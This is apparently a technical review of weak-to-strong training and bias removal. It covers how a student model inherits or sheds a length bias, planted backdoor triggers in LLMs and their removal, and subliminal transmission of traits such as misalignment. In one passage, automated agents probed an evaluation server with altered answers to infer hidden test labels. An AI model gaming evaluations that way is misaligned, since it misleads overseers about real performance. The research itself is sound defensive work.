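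The method uses confidence to decide what counts as knowledge, so a confident bias passes the test. Consider pairs in which the longer solution has a 20% chance of being better. A 70% teacher without a length bias picks it 38% of the time, and plain finetuning on these labels would teach the student to pick the shorter one. Now suppose that the student starts out confident in the longer solution, so f̂ is 1. With α at 0.75, the blended label is

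0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 = 0.845

With α at 0.5, it is 0.69. In both cases the student trains towards the wrong answer, even though its teacher is right on average.

Because α rises gradually, the teacher's labels dominate early in training and can still correct the bias. If they move the student to the shorter solution early enough, f̂ becomes 0 and the second term reinforces the correction. Otherwise, the second term reinforces the bias. The moving cut-off doesn't help, because a judge that always picks the longer solution still answers "first" half the time when the order is random. Coding the answers as "longer" and "shorter" would make the cut-off act on length, but the developer would have to know how often the longer solution is better.

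EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tested these methods with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. All the models performed almost perfectly on four of the 25 datasets, which left 21 informative ones. The student beat its teacher on all 21, measured by the chance that a model scores a random correct example above a random incorrect one. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at comparable model sizes, so this does not contradict their result for a much larger student.

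The confidence loss can also lower accuracy. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to teach Qwen-14B. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the teacher scored 64.9%. The student scored 65.9% with plain finetuning but only 62.2% with the confidence loss. It reached 89.9% when trained on correct labels, so both methods left much of its ability unused.

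EleutherAI also tried two other versions. One leaves the student's answer unrounded, which turns the second term into a penalty on uncertainty. The other trains only on examples where the student is unsure. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. Training only on unsure examples would be particularly unsuitable for removing a confident bias, because it discards the examples that contradict the bias.

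### Selecting and reweighting the teacher's labels

Another approach is to train on the labels that are most likely to be right. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher's accuracy was around 60%, but not once it reached 70% to 80%. The selection doesn't depend on the student, so it doesn't directly favour the student's bias. It could still weaken the correction if the teacher is most confident on pairs of similar length.

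Selecting by agreement between the two models is riskier. In the length example, they agree on 636 of 1,000 pairs, and the labels on those pairs are 92% accurate, up from 70% across all 1,000. But the selected labels are right in 98% of the pairs where the longer solution is better and in only 86% of the others, so the training set has a length bias of about 12.5 points even though the teacher is unbiased. The filter also removes every label that contradicts the student.

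A filter can use the student's internal features without using its answers. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers to predict the teacher's labels from Llama's activations, then dropped the roughly 10% of examples where the classifier and the label disagreed most. Because the classifiers learn from the teacher's labels, they don't automatically reproduce a preference in the student's answers. In another test, EleutherAI replaced the teacher's labels with the classifiers' predictions. Both methods did worse than plain finetuning overall, though they sometimes helped on individual datasets.

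Reweighting keeps all the labels but changes how much each one counts. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues, in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, derived a weight for image classifiers in 2022. Their teachers were larger than the students, but the algebra doesn't depend on size. If the teacher is wrong with probability p, and D is the loss on the wrong label divided by the loss on the correct one, the weight is

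1 / (1 + p(D − 1))

The average loss on the teacher's labels is 1 + p(D − 1) times the loss on the correct label, so the weight cancels the distortion exactly.

In principle, this separates knowledge from bias very well, because labels have little effect where the student is confidently right and a large effect where it is confidently wrong. For example, with a teacher that is wrong 30% of the time, if the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, D is about 58 and the label gets a weight of 0.05. If that probability is only 0.05, the weight is 1.42.

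D is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing which answer is correct. Iliopoulos and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels. For each new example, they look up trusted examples on which the teacher and student were similarly confident, and average the results. A confident correct answer and a confident biased one can match the same trusted examples, and would then get the same weight. Adding the difference in length to the lookup would help, but only for a bias that the developer already suspects. Iliopoulos and colleagues also cap the weights at 1, which removes the extra emphasis on the student's confident mistakes.

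Lang and colleagues use correct labels from other datasets to train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. On the target task, they train the student on its own answer when this estimate is above 80%. Otherwise they use the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, accuracy rose from 88.1% under plain finetuning to 90.6% on science questions, from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ, and from 81.4% to 83.9% on a test of everyday reasoning.

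For a biased student, the outcome depends on the data used to train that estimate. In the length example, the student is right 77% of the time when it picks the longer solution and 95% of the time when it picks the shorter one. An estimator that had learned this pattern would send the longer picks, and only those, to the teacher. This would produce the same labels as the last rule in the earlier table, which have a bias of 24 points in the other direction. An estimator trained on data where longer answers were nearly always better wouldn't learn the pattern, and would estimate that the student knows the answer when it is only following length.

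### Retraining on the student's answers

Once a student outperforms its teacher, its answers are better labels than the teacher's. EleutherAI had its trained student relabel the training data, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the new labels, and repeated this, but performance did not consistently improve. EleutherAI had expected that many rounds would lead to whatever pattern is easiest for the pretrained model to express, whether or not it is related to the task.

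For a student that starts out biased, the linear model of finetuning predicts the same thing. Suppose a share k of the length bias survives training on an unbiased teacher's labels. A fresh copy starts with the full bias again, and now its labels are biased too. After n rounds, counting the first, the surviving share is

1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

With k at 9%, the share grows to 17% after the second round and 25% after the third, and approaches 100% with further rounds. Training the same student further, instead of a fresh copy, would keep the share at 9% because the labels would match the student's own predictions. Neither approach removes more of the bias, because only the original teacher's labels contradict it. Keeping only the student's confident answers would not change this if the student is confident in its biased answers.

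### Methods found by automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search in parallel for better methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. For comparison, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the student's knowledge without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best of these recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

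Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | Gap recovered | Main evidence beyond the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 93% | Whether the student's answers are confident and stay consistent when the two responses swap places |
| Label correction | 78% | The untrained student's own preferences |
| Overlap density | 75% | Whether responses that look similar in the student's internal features have the same weak label |
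| Confident examples first | 68% | The teacher's confidence |
| Learnability | 62% | How far the student's loss on each example falls during training |

The two methods that make the most use of the student's own answers recovered the most. They are also the two most likely to preserve a bias. The consistency search scores candidate students by

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability of preferring the first response and p′ is the same probability after the two swap places. A judge that always picks the longer response with certainty gets the maximum score of 1. The method can therefore remove a preference for whichever response comes first, but not one for length. Its only protection against a length bias is an earlier stage that trains on the teacher's labels, and even that stage gives little weight to labels that disagree with a direction found in the student's activations.

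The label correction method uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's initial preference. Suppose the student gives the longer response a probability of 90%, and a teacher that is right 70% of the time picks the shorter one. The odds for the longer response fall from 9 to 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9, so the corrected label still favours it at 79%. A single label from this teacher can reverse the student's choice only if the student was less than 70% confident. The method also estimates the teacher's error rates by comparing the teacher with the student, so it may mistake the student's bias for teacher error.

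The agents' high scores also depended on trusted labels. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the gap recovered. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed single answers and used the change in score to work out the correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search. A developer without trusted labels could use the resulting methods but could not run this search. Since the score reflects overall accuracy, an unbiased student scores no higher than an equally accurate biased one.

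Better evidence comes from tasks that the agents had not used in the search. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, twice what the human-tuned methods recovered on code. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy use of the student's initial answers, which were much weaker on code. They also tried the label correction method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within noise, because the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

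## When the teacher or the training data carry a bias of their own

The weak teacher in the length example favours neither long nor short solutions, but a real teacher may well prefer one or the other. For example, a teacher could still be right in 70% of pairs overall, but in 85% of pairs where the longer solution is better and only 55% where the shorter one is better. Its length bias would be 30 points, larger than the student's 24.

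To see what a student learns from this teacher, code each label as +1 for the first solution and −1 for the second. The average label for a pair is then

(a_L + a_S − 1) × truth + (a_L − a_S) × length

a_L is the teacher's accuracy when the longer solution is better, and a_S is its accuracy when the shorter one is. Truth is +1 if the first solution is better and −1 if the second is, and length is +1 if the first solution is longer and −1 if the second is. For this teacher, the average is 0.4 × truth + 0.3 × length. The 0.4 is the factor 1 − 2r from the flip-rate formula, and the 0.3 is the teacher's length bias.

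### Right choices from a biased teacher

When the shorter solution is better, the two terms have opposite signs, but the average label still favours the right solution by 0.1. The average favours the right solution whenever the teacher beats chance on these pairs, so a student that can identify the better solution and fits the averages exactly would always choose correctly. A teacher with an accuracy of 92% when the longer solution is better and 48% when the shorter one is better is also right in 70% of pairs. But its average label is wrong whenever the shorter solution is better, and more labels would only make the student more confident in the wrong answer.

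Even when the student always picks the better solution, its probabilities absorb the teacher's bias. It gives the better solution a probability of 85% when that solution is the longer one, but only 55% when it is the shorter one. If the student is a reward model, the difference between two rewards usually corresponds to the log-odds of the preference. The better solution's reward would then be higher by 1.73 when it is longer but only by 0.20 when it is shorter, so reinforcement learning would still favour length. The teacher's unequal error rates also shift the student's threshold, so the student would pick the longer solution whenever that solution had more than a 12.5% chance of being better.

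A student with limited capacity does worse. The linear student from the earlier example initially needed 0.50 units of evidence to pick the shorter solution, and the unbiased teacher lowered this to 0.10 when every pair differed in length. Under the same conditions, the biased teacher raises it to 0.85, because the student ends up with a weight of 0.36 on evidence and 0.31 on length. If a 70% teacher's length bias exceeds 16 points, this student ends up more biased than it started, because the teacher's noise shrinks the evidence weight while its length preference keeps the length weight up.

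### Skewed data for the teacher and the student

A teacher can acquire a bias from its own training data, and the examples it later labels can also be skewed. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Liu, Dong and Lei, analyses both problems together. It uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the photographs show cows in pastures or camels in deserts, and these form the majority group. The minority group contains the exceptions, such as a cow in a desert. In pairs of solutions where the longer one is usually better, the minority group would be the pairs where the shorter one is better.

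The teacher trains on labelled examples, a share ηℓ of which belongs to the minority. It then labels new examples, which have a minority share of ηu, and the student trains on those labels. The test data have a minority share of ηt, which is 0.5 for a balanced test.

Both models are linear in fixed features. Core features determine the answer, and group features indicate which group an example belongs to. Each model uses every core feature both alone and multiplied by each of its group features, so the weight on an animal's shape, for example, can vary with the background. The teacher therefore has p_T versions of each core feature, and the student has p_S, which is no larger than p_T.

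Excess risk is the average squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. For large datasets with many core features, the teacher's excess risk is

c × [p_T + (ηt − ηℓ)² × ‖μ_T‖²/σ²]

The factor c is the variance of the noise in the teacher's training labels, multiplied by the number of core features per labelled example. The vector μ_T is the difference between the two groups' averages in the teacher's group features, and σ² is the variance within a group. The p_T term is the error from estimating p_T versions of each weight from noisy labels. The other term is the error from testing on a different mixture from the one the teacher learned on. A line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near their average, and its expected squared error grows with the square of the distance from there.

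The student's excess risk is

c × [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(ηu − ηℓ)μ_T + (ηt − ηu)Ξμ_S‖²/σ²]

plus a term that becomes negligible with enough weak labels. The vector μ_S is the difference between the groups in the student's features. The matrix Ξ measures how far the two models' group features overlap, and ‖Ξ‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

If the group features are unrelated, Ξ is zero and the bracket reduces to 1 + (ηu − ηℓ)² × ‖μ_T‖²/σ². The student cannot represent how the teacher's errors vary with the group, so it learns their average over the new examples. That average is least harmful when the new examples have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

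The table shows the results for p_T = 2, a group separation ‖μ_T‖²/σ² of 20, unrelated group features and a balanced test. The results omit the common factor c.

| Minority share in the teacher's training data | Minority share in the examples it labels | Teacher's excess risk | Student's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
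| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

When a teacher is trained on 40% minority examples, whether the student beats it depends on which examples are chosen for labeling. The student beats the teacher only while the minority share of those examples stays above about 15.5%, and at 10% it is worse than the teacher. For other teachers, lowering the share from 40% to 10% makes the student worse whenever the separation exceeds 12.5 × (p_T − 1).

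When the teacher was trained on 10% minority examples, balancing the new examples counterintuitively raises the student's excess risk from 1.0 to 4.2. The advice against balancing changes when the models' features overlap, because the two terms in the student's formula can then partly cancel. If the group features are identical, the student's formula becomes the same as the teacher's, and the student gains nothing from any mixture of new examples.

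These formulas describe a narrower kind of bias than the length example does. In their setting, both models can represent the truth and all the error comes from noise in a limited training set, so the error vanishes as the teacher's labelled data grow. More labels from the same raters would not remove a preference that those raters consistently taught the teacher. Like the earlier theorems that assume a best fit, the formulas also leave out any bias the student started with.

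Liu, Dong and Lei tested their predictions on four image datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the original training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. In BFFHQ, a face dataset, 99.5% of the images show young women or old men. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object, each originally on its usual kind of background. The fourth dataset pairs cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones. The researchers used ten pairs of pretrained vision models on each dataset and trained only the final classification layer.

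When the teacher had balanced training data, adding minority examples to the student's set raised the student's average accuracy in all ten pairs on both Waterbirds and BFFHQ, and in seven of ten on ImageNet-9. When the teacher had the original skewed data, changing the student's set from the same skew to an even balance lowered the student's accuracy in seven of ten pairs on Waterbirds, eight on BFFHQ and nine on ImageNet-9. The prediction therefore holds in most cases, for classification as well as regression.

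### Retraining on confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy for mismatched data. After ordinary finetuning on the weak labels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident, and retrain the student on the teacher's labels for those examples. The retraining uses a generalized cross-entropy loss:

(1 − P^q) / q

P is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its slope is P^q times the slope of cross-entropy, so labels to which the student assigns a low probability have less influence. With q at 0.7, a label with a probability of 5% has 12% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy.

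The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with plain finetuning on weak labels. Each comparison paired either a balanced teacher with skewed new examples or a skewed teacher with balanced new examples. The table gives the average improvements as percentages of plain finetuning's accuracy.

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +7.0% | +21.1% |
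| BFFHQ | +4.3% | +3.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | +11.7% | no defined worst group |

When the teacher was skewed, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. On Waterbirds, using all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1.0. The selection helped because almost all the confident examples came from the majority group, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's skewed mixture.

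This mechanism is worrying if the student starts out with a length bias, because the student may be least confident when the evidence favours the shorter solution and its bias favours the longer one. Selection would then discard many of the pairs that contradict the bias, and the loss would reduce the influence of corrections that the student finds implausible. The experiments don't test this, because the image models started with a new final layer. The method needs no group labels for training, but Liu, Dong and Lei chose q and the share of examples to keep by grid search. Any validation data they needed came from a balanced set with known answers.

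### An unbiased teacher and a biased student

Knowledge distillation trains a student to match a teacher's output probabilities. Developers mostly use it to make a small model from a large one, so the student is usually the weaker model. Its results are still relevant to whether a teacher's lack of bias carries over to the student.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, trained teachers that had very little bias by minimising the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student using data with a spurious correlation. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the misleading feature is words such as "never". The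 table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Teacher | Student trained on dataset labels and teacher outputs | Student trained on teacher outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% (91.9%) | 67.9% (87.9%) | 84.9% (88.6%) |
| CelebA | 90.7% (92.9%) | 62.0% (95.6%) | 84.4% (93.7%) |
| MultiNLI | 78.8% (80.3%) | 46.2% (57.5%) | 51.0% (57.3%) |

The fall from 78.8% to 46.2% on MultiNLI is the largest in the table, but it overstates the loss of debiasing. The student's average accuracy also fell by almost 23 points, which suggests that much of the drop came from the student being worse at the task overall. CelebA is clearer evidence of lost debiasing, because the student trained on both sources had a higher average accuracy than its teacher but was 29 points less accurate on the worst group.

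On the two image sets, the dataset labels caused most of the students' loss of accuracy on the worst group, relative to the teacher. The labels were correct, but they came with a spurious correlation that the student could exploit. Students trained without them kept most, but not all, of the teacher's accuracy on that group. A developer who mixes old preference data into the finetuning set, perhaps to preserve the student's general abilities, could bring back a length bias in the same way.

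The remaining losses are roughly what we would expect from the surviving share λ/(λ + s). Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a misleading background, so the teacher's outputs rarely teach the student to ignore the background.

Lee and Lee's method copies the teacher's last layer into the student, trains the other layers to match the teacher's internal features, and gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The method raised accuracy on the worst group to 87.5% on Waterbirds, 89.5% on CelebA and 70.2% on MultiNLI. The extra weight had to be large. On Waterbirds, a weight of 50 gave the 87.5% result, while a weight of 5 gave only 76.6%. Choosing the weight required a small set of examples with known groups. Copying the last layer makes sense when the teacher is the better model, but a strong student would inherit a weak teacher's way of turning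 features into predictions.

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) ran a broader comparison of language and vision models of several sizes, using standard training and eight debiasing methods. They measured bias as the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on data where the spurious correlation fails. Students generally ended up more biased than their teachers. A larger teacher did not reliably help, and for the smallest students under standard training it widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Debiasing carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size.

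A debiased student also gained little from having a teacher. On the language tasks, its accuracy on examples where the correlation fails stayed within about a point of the same model's accuracy without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues partly blame the students' limited capacity, which would matter less for a student larger than its teacher. They propose better training data, repeated distillation and starting the student from the teacher's weights, but the last is impossible when the aim is to keep the knowledge in the student's own weights.

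### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the bias concerned the task the student was trained on. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them. In the best-known case, they gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and finetuned a student on the remaining data. The student then named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can also pass through number sequences.

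Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, meaning the same pretrained parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism that would explain why a shared base model matters. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations in one direction. An instruction such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs. The same direction would probably mean something else in a model with different parameters.

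A teacher that only picks the better of two solutions can still pass on hidden signals through its choices, though it has less room to do so than a teacher that writes text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* lists a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that biases a student using existing preference data, selected for agreement with a teacher that has the bias. So even if a developer removes every mention of length from the finetuning data, a preference for length may still pass to the student.

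The student may also change in ways that a test for the teacher's own trait would miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how a teacher with one trait affects how likely the student is to show each of several others. For example, if the teacher's favourite colour is emerald, the student can become more likely to give related answers as well as emerald.

It is unclear how far all this applies to learned biases. According to the press summary from Nature Asia, the traits studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple, and more complex ones need further study. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that earlier studies used only teachers that liked the thing being tested, so they can't show whether a student acquires the preference or just a tendency to mention that thing, which is quite different from a bias such as judging long solutions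 too kindly.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can share a bias because they learned from similar data, even if neither taught the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For questions with four options, the figure would be 33% if errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong answers. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

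*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In its weak-to-strong experiments, students gained more from teachers whose knowledge complemented their own, which fits Dong and colleagues' analysis of overlapping features. Correlated errors also undermine methods that estimate accuracy without labels by assuming that models err independently.

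In the length example, a teacher with no length bias can still fail to correct the student if the two make similar errors. The student makes 140 mistakes in the 500 pairs where the shorter solution is better, and a 70% accurate teacher with independent errors corrects 98 of them. A teacher that repeats 55% of the student's mistakes corrects only 63. If it is right on 287 of the other 360 pairs, it is still right on 350 of the 500, or 70%, and if it is also right on 70% of the pairs outside these 500, its measured length bias is zero. But most of its labels are wrong on the pairs that the student gets wrong. If those pairs share a feature that the student can detect, finetuning will reinforce the student's mistakes.

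### Choosing a teacher

The first thing to find out about a prospective teacher is its accuracy on examples where the student's bias points to the wrong answer. Overall accuracy won't show this. Given the calculation above, it also seems worth measuring the teacher's accuracy separately on the student's own mistakes, if enough trusted labels exist. With about 400 trusted labels on pairs where the shorter solution is better, an accuracy of 55% is two standard errors above chance. Showing that the teacher's length bias is below 16 points takes a similar check on pairs where the longer solution is better.

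If the only available teachers are biased, two with opposite biases may be better than one. If two teachers are each 70% accurate and have length biases of +30 and −30 points, averaging their labels cancels the length term and leaves 0.4 × truth. Such pairs may well exist, since some judges reward padding and others penalise it. The two biases must be similar in size on the same kind of data, and confirming this again requires trusted labels.

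A teacher made from a copy of the student is convenient but risky, because it shares the student's base model and probably many of its errors. An equally accurate model from a different family is safer, because it has a different base model and probably shares fewer of the student's errors. However, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that having different developers is weak evidence that two models make different mistakes, so the overlap in their errors has to be measured.

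Human raters share no parameters with the student, so they have no obvious way to pass on biases through the hidden transmission that depends on a common base model. But raters given the same instructions as those who produced the original preference data would probably favor length too, however many of them a developer hires. A rater who consults a language model may also pick up its errors. Someone who runs the program or checks the steps of a proof has less reason to be swayed by length, and can be a useful teacher even if many of their checks are wrong.

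## Experiments on removing a learned bias by finetuning

Few experiments start with a biased student and measure how much of the bias finetuning removes. Of the four closest to the length example, two used no teacher, one combined a small teacher with correct labels, and one used only a weaker model's answers.

### Photographs with a misleading link to gender

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) finetuned pretrained image models on small datasets and varied the contents of those datasets. One task was to recognise bags under the eyes in the CelebA photographs. Their test set had equal numbers of men and women, but women made up only 20% of the people with eyebags. A model can use this link and wrongly predict eyebags on men. Wang and Russakovsky measured the bias as the false positive rate on women minus the rate on men.

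The student was MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabeled photographs, and the finetuning set had 1,024 images with correct labels. The researchers changed the share of women among the finetuning images with eyebags, once by collecting different images and once by reweighting the existing ones. They did not change the test set. The table also gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random face with eyebags higher than a random face without them.

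| Women among finetuning images with eyebags | Bias (new images) | AUC (new images) | Bias (reweighting) | AUC (reweighting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | −0.46 | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.89 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

Moving from 20% to 30% with new images cut the bias almost in half without a visible drop in AUC. At 40% the bias was nearly gone, but the AUC had dropped by three points. Some drop is expected when a model stops using gender, because gender helps predict eyebags in this test set. The drop might be smaller on a balanced test set. In a second task, recognising chairs in everyday scenes, the same move from 20% to 40% with 5,000 images changed the bias of a network pretrained on pictures of places from −0.024 to −0.002, and its AUC stayed at 0.84.

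These figures reflect more than the pretraining bias that finetuning overwrote. A finetuning set in which only 20% of the people with eyebags are women itself teaches the bias, so changing the set removes a source of new bias as well as correcting the old one. Wang and Russakovsky isolated the inherited bias in another experiment. They pretrained one network to tell men from women and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, then finetuned all four on eleven other attributes with 1,024 images each. For seven attributes, the network pretrained on gender ended up no more biased than the most biased of the others. For the remaining four, including eyebags, it was more biased than all three. With eyebags, the difference disappeared only after about 4,096 images. The inherited bias was more persistent when the attribute was harder to see than gender, and when the finetuning data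 linked the two more strongly.

This agrees with the formula λ/(λ + s) for the share of a bias that survives finetuning, which falls as the data exercise the bias more. But the networks were small by current standards, and every label was correct.

### A small teacher and a planted trigger

When researchers plant a bias themselves, they know exactly what they are trying to remove. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) started with three language models that classified texts well unless a text contained a certain trigger. If it did, the models gave a fixed answer, such as "negative" for a film review, whatever the review said. These models, the students, had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Vicuna and Qwen families. The teacher was BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that the researchers had trained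 on clean examples of the same task.

They finetuned the students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. None of the finetuning texts contained the trigger. The loss had three parts:

L = α × CE(student, correct label) + β × KL(teacher, student) + γ × D

KL is the divergence between the two models' output probabilities, and D is the average squared distance between their internal features at the last layer. For comparison, the researchers also finetuned each student on the correct labels alone. The table gives the results for the Llama student on film reviews. Before any of this finetuning, each trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

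| Trigger | Works after correct labels alone | Works after correct labels and teacher | Accuracy after correct labels alone | Accuracy after correct labels and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 99.8% | 2.2% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 99.9% | 9.8% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| A grammatical structure | 17.3% | 15.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% |

The teacher accounted for nearly all of the drop in how often the first two triggers worked. It helped very little with the grammatical structure, because ordinary finetuning had already reduced that trigger's success rate to 17.3%. The method was less thorough on a task with four kinds of news story, where the grammatical trigger still worked 46.8% of the time in the Vicuna student, down from 95.2% with correct labels alone. Adding the teacher never lowered a student's accuracy by more than three points on any of the three tasks.

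However, this success is weak evidence that finetuning on a teacher's answers works. When Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on the fixed-sentence trigger, copying the teacher's outputs left the trigger working 84.3% of the time in the Llama student, 91.2% in Vicuna and 68.5% in Qwen. Matching the teacher's internal features lowered these rates to 5.4%, 5.8% and 32.6%. On texts without a trigger, the teacher's answers mostly repeat the correct labels, so copying them gives the student little new information, while matching a long vector of features constrains it far more.

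That constraint could hurt the student on other tasks. A small model can classify film reviews well, so a student loses little by adopting its features. But a student that judges difficult proofs needs features that its weak teacher doesn't have.

### Fifteen planted behaviours and a weaker model's answers

A 2026 experiment used no correct labels. The student was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, and the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. One team planted fifteen behaviours in the student, each with its own trigger. A second team, which never trained on the triggers, then tried to remove the behaviours by finetuning the student on Llama's answers to general requests from Alpaca, a public dataset.

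The researchers scored each saved version of the student on removal and capability. Removal was the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour no longer appeared. Capability was the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as a share of the student's score before the removal began. A developer could trivially achieve some removal by sending some prompts to the original student and the rest to a useless model that never shows the behaviour. This would lower capability by one percentage point for each percentage point of removal, so a removal method is worth having only if it keeps more capability at the same level of removal.

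Finetuning on Llama's answers removed planted behaviours but often substantially reduced the student's capability. The most successful remedy was a short second phase of training on answers that the original, still biased student had written to ordinary prompts. This recovered much of the lost capability and brought back little of the planted behaviour. Removal and capability both seemed to peak after ten steps, or 320 answers. The quick recovery suggests that the first phase suppressed the student's mathematical ability without destroying it.

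Another variant did worse than training on Llama's answers alone. Half of its training examples were the student's own answers, marked by a tag in the prompt. This was meant to preserve capability under the tag while removing the behaviour everywhere.

The researchers caution that finetuning on answers written by the biased student may bring the behaviour back through subliminal learning, even when nothing in the text shows it. They expect this risk to grow as models become more capable. Repeating a small number of distinct answers might limit it.

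A length bias is a more obvious problem for the second phase than the planted behaviours were. Those appeared only after a trigger, so the student's answers to ordinary prompts didn't contain them. But a length-biased judge shows its bias whenever it compares two solutions of different lengths. If the second phase used the original student's choices, the formula for a biased teacher gives an average label of 0.68 × truth + 0.24 × length, which would train the length bias back in. The developer would have to use the student's answers from other kinds of work, such as solving problems, and hope that they restored its skill at judging too.

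### The cost of another model's answers

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, offer an explanation for the lost capability. They had GPT-4.1 write answers to everyday questions in which it showed concern for animals. In one version of the data GPT-4.1 also revised those answers, and in another the student, Qwen3.5-4B, revised them itself. After training on its own revisions, the student did better on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, than after training on GPT-4.1's, but it showed less concern for animals.

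The loss seems to depend on how closely the revisions resemble what the student would have written, rather than on the quality of the outside model. Revisions by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, while revisions by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, preserved it about as well as the student's own. This conflicts with the earlier advice to choose a teacher from a different family, whose errors overlap less with the student's. The conflict may be milder when the teacher acts only as a judge. A teacher that answers only "first" or "second" gives the student no prose to imitate, so its labels might do less damage than its written reasoning.

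de la Fuente and Conmy then studied when to add the student's own answers. They finetuned Qwen3-32B on responses written by Claude and meant to make the student less self-interested. This reduced harmful actions in test scenarios but also lowered the GPQA score. Mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated requests from the start recovered most of the loss and kept the improvement in behaviour. Adding them only afterwards also restored the GPQA score, but it wore away the new behaviour. When Sonnet answered the same requests, the score didn't recover, so extra data alone was not what helped.

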